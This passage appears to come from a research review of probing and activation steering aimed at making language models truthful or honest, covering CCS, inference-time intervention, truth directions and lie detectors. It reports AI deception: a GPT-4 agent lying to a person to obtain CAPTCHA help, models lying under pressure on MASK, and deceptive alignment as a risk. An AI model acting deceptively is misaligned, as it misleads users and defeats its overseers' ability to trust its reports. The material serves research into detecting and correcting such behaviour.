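In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 under more realistic conditions. On a dataset of political claims, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt clearly specified which property to judge. On sequences of safe and malicious computer commands, the unsupervised methods did poorly even with equal numbers of each, partly because they picked up features such as length. They often did worse when malicious examples were rare or absent from the training data, as they would be in practice.

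A third test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should assign low confidence to the opinions, but many methods assigned them as much confidence as the mathematics. One method, which repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples, classed all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes and adding a supervised loss on an easy dataset to the CCS loss. Both remedies helped in some cases, but no method was reliable on all three challenges. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed. Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers, so nobody can check whether the probe has found truth or something else.

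## Inference-time intervention, or steering a model towards true answers

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, whereas a probe only reads them. If some direction separates true statements from false ones, a researcher can push the activations along it and see whether the answers become more truthful. This also tests whether the model uses what the probe found, since pushing along an unused direction should leave the answers unchanged.

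### Correcting a network's grammar

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. Their probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, identified this from the upper layer with about 90% accuracy in sentences where the network gave the higher probability to the right form of the verb, and 62% where it gave the higher probability to the wrong one. In the second group, the information was often already faulty at the subject itself.

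They therefore stopped the network just after the subject and applied the probes to its activations. They compared the probes' prediction with the correct answer, moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and let the network read on. For a linear probe with the usual log loss, this correction is

h′ = h + η(y − p)w

where y is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, p is the probe's probability of "plural", w is the probe's weights, and η sets the size of the step (Giulianelli and colleagues used 0.5). If the subject is singular and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.7, the formula subtracts 0.35 times w. If the probe is already confident and right, almost nothing changes.

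The network had scored the right verb higher than the wrong one in 78.1% of the test sentences, and the correction raised this to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network had given the wrong form "suggest" a score of −5.70, just above −5.75 for "suggests". After the correction, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose slightly to −5.69. The scores for the rest of the sentence hardly changed.

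This is good evidence that the network used the information the probes had found. But the method can't be used to repair a model in use, because the correction requires the right answer for every sentence.

### A test made of popular misconceptions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement with inference-time intervention (ITI), which learns a direction from labelled examples and then applies the same push to every new question. They started from the idea that a model sometimes "knows" the right answer but still gives a wrong one, so they needed questions on which this was likely to happen.

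The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark published three months before the ELK report. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories from health to superstition, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. A model trained on human text may learn the same misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 in the comparison answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful at the time. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

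TruthfulQA counts an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% for truth by replying "No comment" to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also score whether an answer is informative. The main measure in the ITI experiments is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative. Because human marking is expensive, Li and colleagues mostly used two versions of GPT-3, one fine-tuned to judge truth and the other to judge informativeness.

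### How the intervention works

The attention step in each layer of a language model consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head gathers its own selection of information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds the results to the running activation. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the study, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers. ITI works on these outputs:

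1. Join each question to each of its reference answers, true and false. This gives 5,918 question-answer pairs.
2. Run each pair through the frozen model and save every head's output x at the last token.
3. Train a separate linear probe for each head, p = sigmoid(θ · x), on four-fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each of these heads, choose a truth direction θ of length 1 and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
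6. While the model writes an answer, replace each chosen head's output with x + ασθ at every token, where α is the strength of the push.

Probes on many heads did no better than guessing. The best probe, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues give 50% as the baseline, but each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so a probe that always output "false" would score about 56%. A probe trained on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so a single head held nearly all the information a linear probe could extract.

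Suppose a head's output had only three numbers, with x = (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), θ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and σ = 0.1. At α = 15 the push is 15 × 0.1 × θ, or (0.9, 0, 1.2), and the new output is (1.1, −0.5, 1.3). The output's position along θ has moved from 0.2 to 1.7, and the middle number is unchanged because θ is zero there.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 heads and α = 15 after trying various settings on 81 questions. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside the normal range of a head's output, so it is surprising that the model still writes sensible English. It evidently tolerates large disturbances in a few heads, since pushing them 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed its behaviour. Pushing every head scored 35.4%, against 42.3% for pushing only the best ones.

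The push is the same for every question and every token, so developers can add it permanently to the model's weights, which requires no extra computation when the model runs. But ITI also applies the push when the model was already about to say something true.

### The best detector is not the best lever

Step 5 does not specify which direction to use. Li and colleagues compared three on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength: the probe's weights, which Giulianelli and colleagues had used; the difference of means between true and false answers; and the direction from CCS.

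| Direction | α | True × informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | – | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 |

Steering along the difference of means gained almost 12 points, while steering along the probe weights gained only about four, even though the probe was trained to separate true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. The linguists' warning that a model may not use what a probe finds therefore applies even to directions within a single head.

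The CCS result is weak evidence against CCS. Most of the method's success had come from pairs that differ only in the answer "Yes" or "No". Li and colleagues instead paired a true and a false answer to each question, and these answers can differ in length, wording and much else. They also used labels to decide which end of the CCS direction was true.

### Gains and costs

The best-known result concerns Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The abstract reports that ITI raised its truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Those figures are actually the product of truth and informativeness; truth alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Vicuna is another model built on LLaMA. Dividing the product by the truth score gives the informativeness column:

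| Model | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 97.7 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 92.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 38.9 |

Alpaca improved with almost no loss of informativeness, but Vicuna's informativeness fell by nine points. As the intervention strength α increases, the model more often answers "I have no comment", which the standard prompt recommends whenever the model is not completely certain. The combined score therefore rises with α at first and then falls. Li and colleagues suggest that users choose α according to how much they want to avoid false answers.

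ITI also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the actual next token, rose from 2.56 to 2.92 for Alpaca and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna, so Vicuna's typical probability for the correct next token roughly halved.

ITI raised multiple-choice scores by only four to six points, while it doubled Alpaca's score for written answers. In the multiple-choice test, the model writes nothing and scores a point if it gives a true reference answer a higher probability than the false ones. ITI seems to have changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked answers supplied to them.

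The published answers from LLaMA-7B show both real corrections and lucky ones. Without ITI, the model wrote that people with type O blood make the best CEOs. With ITI, it wrote that blood type and success as a CEO are unrelated. On 22 questions about superstitions, ITI turned eight false answers into true ones and made no true answers false. It did worse on questions about the weather, where ten of 17 answers were false both with and without it. When asked where it never stops raining, the model named the rain forest without ITI and the desert with it.

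Simply putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI. When Li and colleagues allowed each method only 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, ITI scored 43.5% on LLaMA-7B, while prompting with some of those questions and their answers scored 49.5%. Combining the two methods scored 51.4%. Neither method follows the benchmark's rules, because Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions. They suspected that showing a model examples would overstate how truthful it is elsewhere.

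Li and colleagues also tested ITI on three other benchmarks, using the directions from TruthfulQA without further tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The Natural Questions gain means little because the model only had to prefer the right answer to one false answer written by GPT-4, so random guessing would score 50%. The MMLU gain is more convincing, though Li and colleagues think it may be partly due to a question format similar to TruthfulQA's.

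The paper's introduction also reports a 40% difference between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's own answers, as a measure of how much the model knows but doesn't say. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a probe that judges whether a given answer is true can get half of them right by guessing, while a model that has to write its own answer to a trick question can't.

### What ITI borrowed

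Li and colleagues call the probe a standard tool, citing Alain and Bengio's paper and Belinkov's review. They trace the idea of changing activations to earlier work on controlling generated text, and Li had already edited activations in a network trained on the board game Othello. They do not cite Giulianelli and colleagues, whose correction is the closest precedent, so they may well have arrived at the idea independently. Their definition of truth and all their labelled data come from TruthfulQA.

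Li and colleagues' work is linked to ELK through CCS. They write, "We follow CCS by eliciting latent knowledge directly from internal activations." "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the ELK report's phrase, but they do not cite the report. They thank Collin Burns for discussions and, like him, worry that training a model to please human or AI raters could reward deception. They cite him, along with Kadavath and colleagues and two other groups, for evidence that models contain true information that they don't output.

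ITI uses little of the CCS method and depends on labels. People can check those labels, because every TruthfulQA question comes with a source that supports the answer. The CCS direction appears only as a baseline, which ITI beats. The study came from Harvard, with support from the US National Science Foundation.

ITI comes close to ELK in one respect, because it tries to change what the model reports, whereas SAPLMA and CCS only read the model's activations. TruthfulQA is also a better source of labels for this purpose than a list of capital cities, because its false answers are things many people believe. A direction that tracked popular opinion would fail on TruthfulQA, but one that tracked the opinion of careful fact-checkers would still pass, and the ELK report's human simulator could track that same opinion.

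CCS therefore influenced ITI more than it influenced SAPLMA, mostly in ITI's framing. ITI would probably have appeared in some form anyway, because the probe, the benchmark and the practice of pushing activations were all available by 2021, and none of them came from ELK.

### Truth, or the style of TruthfulQA?

A direction learned from one benchmark may capture that benchmark's quirks, and TruthfulQA has several. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of its reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the mistakes were the checkers'. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the answers are wrong or out of date. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of the benchmark online, so newer models may have memorised parts of it. Memorisation is less of a concern for ITI's original results, since LLaMA's poor scores suggest that it had not memorised the benchmark.

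Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without reading the questions. For example, if one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers just one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on the new version, which suggests that they had not been exploiting such rules, and Evans, Chua and Lin considered past results likely valid. The criticism does not affect ITI's results in any case, because the main ones come from written answers and its multiple-choice test scores each option separately, without showing the model the others.

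Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem with the new version in *Judging by the Cover*. They trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length, hedging words and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation mattered most. According to the study's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "No, it doesn't", but it means a probe could learn to detect negation, which is easier than detecting truth.

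To test whether probes learn cues from the wording of TruthfulQA's answers, Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations of nine models, using the benchmark's true and false answers. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the true answer was a bare positive statement and the false one was longer, hedged and opened with a negation. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, and five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%. The Llama classifier scored 63.4% on 131 naturally written pairs. When the researchers removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues and trained on the remaining 476, its score on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0%, still worse than guessing.

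ITI's probes used the same source of labels, so part of the best head's 83.3% may reflect style. If so, steering would partly make a model sound like someone correcting a myth, which often produces a true answer when every question contains a myth. That would explain why written answers improved so much more than multiple choice. Style can't explain the whole gain, because the directions also helped on MMLU. In a few cases ITI also replaced a correct denial with a false claim, changing "There is no country where everyone loves anime" to "Japan is a country where everyone loves anime." Namjoo and colleagues tested other models and did no steering, so a direct test would be to learn ITI's directions from the cleaned pairs and measure how much of the gain remains.

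### Does steering work reliably?

Later researchers have mostly tried to refine the intervention. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey that takes a favourable view of ITI, describes a 2024 method by Bayat and colleagues that adapts the intervention's strength to the context and further improves truthfulness without hurting accuracy on other tasks. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies control theory, the mathematics engineers use to regulate machines. Its method raised Llama-3-8B's combined TruthfulQA score by about 17% and kept more than 96% of the answers informative.

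Comparing such figures across years is risky because the judges have changed. *REAL* (2025), which selects the heads differently, used GPT-5 mini because the GPT-3 judges were no longer available. When its ITI-based version steered Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-5 mini rated 77.6% of the answers truthful but only 27.6% informative. Li and colleagues' judges had rated well over 80% of the steered answers from Alpaca and Vicuna informative. The models differ too, but a gap that large suggests the new judge is much stricter.

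Steering for other purposes has proved erratic. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out that a fixed strength can be too weak for one input and too strong for another, a weakness that ITI shares. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work better where the activations for the wanted and unwanted behaviour are further apart, which may make failures predictable.

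The clearest negative result comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026). In *Detection Without Correction*, they trained probes to detect wrong answers to 500 TriviaQA questions in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, then pushed the activations along the difference of means. None of the six strengths they tried on each model corrected a single answer.

This doesn't refute ITI, because Roy and colleagues intervened at one layer and one token, by at most three standard deviations, while ITI shifts 48 heads at every token, five times as strongly. Oddly, none of the 42 combinations fixed a single answer. An intervention strong enough to change many answers should have fixed a few by luck, so this one probably changed very little. The type of question also matters, because steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. A model that repeats a superstition may well have been trained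 on the correction too, but one that can't name the author of an obscure novel probably never learned it.

Other researchers now steer models towards honesty, meaning that a model says what it believes, rather than towards true answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead, and reports that leading models with high truthfulness scores still often lied under pressure. In a November 2025 study of dishonest models on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Wang and colleagues found that steering for honesty had only a weak effect and that fine-tuning worked better.

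Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got much better results by varying the push from token to token. They gave 50 scenarios to Llama 3.3 70B in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it. They then trained a linear probe on the two sets of replies to get a direction and a threshold. One version of their method leaves a token's activation alone if it lies above the threshold along that direction, and otherwise moves it to a fixed target. With a threshold of 0.5 and a target of 1.7, a token at 0.2 moves by 1.5 and a token at 0.9 doesn't move. As in the grammar experiment of 2018, the size of the push depends on the size of the error, but this method measures the error with the probe, so nobody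 has to supply the right answer.

This raised the model's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. Pushing every token by the same amount restored honesty about as well in Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios, but it lowered the model's scores on all three tests of general ability. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on risky financial advice, which reduced its honesty score to 46.2%. Pushing the copy along the direction they had found in the original model raised the score to 79.4%. They credit their success largely to better training data and a careful choice of layer. But their honest and dishonest examples differ in the instruction the model received, and MASK also pressures models to lie, so the push may work partly by making the model less likely to follow such instructions. That would help against a malicious prompt but would not correct a model's honest mistakes.

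## Truth directions and the meeting of the research lines

In October 2023, two groups posted papers that drew on SAPLMA, CCS and ITI together. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied how models represent simple true and false statements. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) looked for a direction that separates honesty from dishonesty. Only *The Geometry of Truth* cites the ELK report.

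Marks and Tegmark start from cases in which a model seems to know that what it writes is false. In one, an agent built on GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot, then got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human. Marks and Tegmark want a technique that determines whether a model believes a given statement, and they cite the ELK report for that aim. They cite Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Li and colleagues for earlier attempts with probes. In response to Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, they included negated statements in their data. They thank, among others, Oam Patel, a co-author of the ITI paper, and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI.

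### Simple statements on unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that the models would almost certainly know the answers. Each dataset has one topic and one sentence pattern, and the datasets differ greatly from one another:

- Cities: "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and the same statements with "not".
- Translations: "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false), and the same statements with "not".
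- Comparisons: 1,980 statements that one number between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger than another, and 1,980 that it is smaller.
- Combinations: 1,500 pairs of city statements joined by "and", and 1,500 joined by "or".

They added three less tidy collections from earlier work, including SAPLMA's statements about companies.

They also removed some easy clues. They drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements. If they had drawn evenly from a list of countries, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true, because China has so many large cities. In the "and" statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time.

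To decide which activations to probe, the researchers ran a swapping experiment. The prompt contained two city statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied a single activation from that run into a run on the original prompt, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. In Llama 2 13B, three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement (including the full stop), and those over the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The researchers guessed that the group at the end of the statement stored whether the whole statement was true, and trained their probes on it.

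The probes transferred well in the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, they were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whichever training method the researchers used. This is more convincing than SAPLMA's transfer from companies to cities, because number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share no obvious superficial clue. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a general representation of truth develops only as models grow.

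A probe that appears to detect truth might still be detecting likely text. The probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. For negated statements, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another set of probes on 10,000 passages that state no facts and end in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements did not have this problem, so they must detect something besides likelihood.

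Marks and Tegmark concede that, with uncontroversial facts, they cannot separate truth from what most people, or most educated people, believe. The ELK report makes a similar distinction between a reporter that gives what the model knows and one that gives what a human would believe. Marks and Tegmark's paper takes its goal from ELK but deliberately leaves out the cases that make ELK hard.

### Why the best detector is a poor lever

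ITI had worked much better with the difference of means than with a probe's weights. Marks and Tegmark offer an explanation. They call their method mass-mean probing, and its direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The probability that a statement with activation x is true is then sigmoid(θ · x), after subtracting the overall average from x.

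A trained probe can learn a direction different from the truth direction if an unrelated feature overlaps with truth. Suppose activations have two entries. Truth adds (1, 0) to a true statement and subtracts it from a false one, while an unrelated feature, formality, adds s times (0.6, 0.8), where s is −2, 0 or 2 equally often for true and false statements. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. Using it as a detector causes mistakes, because a true statement with s = −2 has −0.2 as its first entry and looks false. The weights (0.8, −0.6) avoid this because their dot product with the formality direction is zero, so every true statement scores 0.8 and every false one −0.8. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, learns this direction.

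The same weights are less suitable for steering the model. Adding (0.8, −0.6) to an activation adds 1.25 units of truth but also removes 0.75 units of formality, which is unrelated to truth, whereas adding the difference of means changes only truth.

When the test data resemble the training data, a correction gives the difference of means the detector's advantage too:

p = sigmoid(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within the true and false groups. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary for reasons other than truth. The statistician R. A. Fisher published this method, linear discriminant analysis, in 1936.

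According to a theorem by Belrose and colleagues about erasing concepts, which Marks and Tegmark cite, no linear probe can do better than giving every statement the same score once the true and false groups have the same average. Removing the difference-of-means direction makes the averages equal, which explains why doing so had reduced Roger's later probes to guessing.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

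Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model two labelled Spanish translations and a third without a label, and added θ to the activations at the end of the third statement. They scaled θ so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. To score the result, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE and computed

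effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

where each D is an average of that difference. If D is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises the false ones to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as real truths. These are the effects on false statements:

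| Training data | 13B, probe weights | 13B, difference of means | 70B, probe weights | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger and smaller | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference of means did better in every comparison here, often much better in the smaller model, although both kinds of truth probe classified the translations about equally well. CCS directions did about as well as probe weights. The difference of means lost its advantage when the researchers subtracted θ from true statements in the 70-billion-parameter model, where every truth direction had an effect between 0.89 and 1.03.

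This is strong evidence that a model's answers about Spanish words depend on a direction learned from statements about cities. The last row complicates this, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, worked nearly as well in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood almost coincide for the Spanish translations used in the test. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the two are opposed, would help to settle whether the push changes truth or only likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also could not explain why adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but weakened their effect on the model.

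### The same facts from an honest and a dishonest speaker

Zou and colleagues came from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, and one of them, Alex Mallen, also led the "quirky" models study at EleutherAI. They wanted to make AI systems more transparent by studying patterns of activity across whole layers instead of single neurons, an idea they borrowed from cognitive neuroscience. In a risk worksheet at the end of their paper, they say the danger they had in mind was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They cite Burns, Azaria and Mitchell, and Li and colleagues as predecessors, along with Alain and Bengio, Belinkov, and Elazar and colleagues from the probing literature. Their distinction between truthfulness and honesty comes from the 2021 work on truthful AI that Burns had also cited.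 They do not cite the ELK report.

To find a direction for honesty, they needed examples that differ in honesty and little else. They took true statements from SAPLMA's dataset and put one of two instructions before each: to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or a dishonest one. The fact that follows is the same in both versions. The method then works like this:

1. Cut each statement off after every token in turn, and save the activation of the last token under both instructions.
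2. Subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one.
3. Reverse the sign of every other difference.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) and keep the first component.

Step 3 is necessary because PCA begins by subtracting the average. Suppose two differences are (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3). Their average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves only (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), so PCA would return the noise. Reversing the second difference gives (−2, 0.3). The average is now (0, 0.3), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so PCA finds the direction the two original differences share.

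In more than 90% of new examples, the resulting direction identified which instruction a model had received. To make a lie detector, Zou and colleagues reversed the honesty scores and added them up over the middle 20 layers at each token. They tried it on short stories, including one in which a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report a grade from memory. The model first answered truthfully that it got a D−. When asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly.

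Zou and colleagues support the detector only with such examples. They report no false-alarm rate and leave a full evaluation to future work. They noticed that the detector also responded to hallucinations and to phrases like "say that I did better", in which the model only discusses lying. These responses are unsurprising given the training data, in which every statement was true. The direction therefore can't represent the difference between true and false statements. It represents whatever changes when a model plays a dishonest person, which includes the role itself and may include preparing a false ending to an unfinished sentence. Later researchers reused this kind of data for deception probes.

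The paper also contains a truth probe, built with the same PCA method but a different prompt. It puts a question and an answer before the words "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and reads the last activation. The table compares this with two other ways of getting an answer to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from Llama 2 chat models. The first picks the answer with the highest probability, and the second asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

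| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's rating | PCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 58.2 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first column largely to dishonesty, meaning the model knowingly gives answers that conflict with its own concept of truth. This is doubtful for the largest model, because asking it for a rating gained 29 of the 40 points, so it could report most of the information in its activations. An answer's probability also depends on its wording, as Azaria and Mitchell had found. The smallest model is a better example of information that appears in the activations but not in the answers.

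Steering the 7-billion-parameter model by adding a fixed honesty direction raised its score on the same test only from 31.0% to 34.1%. Another version runs each input under both a truthful and an untruthful instruction and adds the difference in activations. It reached 47.9% but needed more than three times as much computation.

### Why a probe can get "not" backwards

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann had found with negated statements. Bürger's team wanted to detect lies, which they define as false statements that a model makes knowingly. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Bürger presents the work as a response to Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Neither the summary nor the conference slides mention ELK, although the summary includes CCS as a rival method.

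Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements separate along two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, separates them in the same way whether or not the statement contains a "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, separates negated statements the opposite way round. In a simplified form, a statement's activation is

a = m + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where m is the average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. This gives four cases:

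| Statement | τ | p | a − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is in Libya | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| Tripoli is in Peru | −1 | 1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Tripoli is not in Libya | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Tripoli is not in Peru | 1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The sign of t_P is positive whenever the sentence mentions Libya, with or without the "not". So t_P tracks whether the words belong together, which is roughly what Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers seemed to have learned. Marks and Tegmark had proposed a similar feature, "close association", to explain their plots.

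Suppose someone trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements only. The average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P), so up to a constant the probe's direction is w = t_G + t_P. On a negated statement it scores

w · (a − m) = τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so only the lengths of the two directions matter. If t_G has length 2 and t_P length 1, the score is 3τ and the probe classifies negated statements correctly. If the lengths are equal, the score is always zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_G has length 1 and t_P length 2, the score is −3τ and the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Levinstein and Herrmann's 37% to 41% accuracy on negated facts resembles a noisy version of this case, though they used SAPLMA's multilayer network, for which the formula isn't exact.

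The same expression predicts a pattern across layers. Marks and Tegmark plotted the city statements and their negations at successive layers of Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions were then at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. The expression gives this pattern if t_P is longer than t_G in early layers and shorter in later ones.

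*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the reversal directly. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and began to work only in the middle layers, so testing them only on affirmative statements would have missed the failure.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because the t_P terms cancel in the averages and leave a vector along t_G. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) writes the general direction as proportional to the sum of the affirmative and negated truth directions, and the polarity-sensitive one as proportional to their difference. The cancellation also explains why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better after training on statements together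 with their opposites.

Bürger and colleagues built a detector on this idea and trained it on simple labelled statements. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was 94% accurate at telling simple true statements from false ones. A second test, the only one of the two to measure lie detection in the ordinary sense, used 52 realistic scenarios from an earlier study, with Llama 3 8B itself writing the lies. The detector was 95% accurate on these, give or take 2 points, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

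The scenario figure has changed between versions of the paper. The published abstract gives 94% for both tests, and slides by Bürger and colleagues give 93.8% for the scenarios. Their abstract on the conference website gives 95% for simple statements and 82% for the scenarios, perhaps from an earlier draft. With 52 scenarios, each one accounts for almost two percentage points, so the decimal in 93.8% means little. The lead over logistic regression in the summary is about eight scenarios.

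"Universal" in the title refers to models, since the two directions appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. Whether t_G covers every kind of truth is a separate question. A reader commenting on Bürger's summary suggested that t_G might only be a combination of narrower features, in which case the detector could fail on, say, French text. Bürger agreed that he could not rule this out, but noted that t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, the realistic scenarios and statements ending in a different punctuation mark. He said that many more such tests were needed.

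### How training could produce a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell had argued that a model needs some notion of truth because a sentence's truth affects what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea experimentally in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Shauli Ravfogel had earlier helped develop amnesic probing, so this work has roots in the linguistic line of research. The abstract presents the paper as a response to recent probing studies, which had found truth directions without explaining where they come from. It does not mention ELK.

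Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small language model, with one layer, on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. A model can predict such text better if it tracks truth. Suppose half of all texts state every fact correctly, while the other half pick each fact at random from 100 possible values. Without using the first fact, a model can do no better than give the right value of the second a probability of 0.505 and each wrong value 0.005. If the model can tell whether the first fact is true, it can give the right value of the second a probability of almost 1 when the first is true, and give all 100 values equal probability when the first is false. Its average loss on the second fact then falls from about 3.0 to about 2.3.

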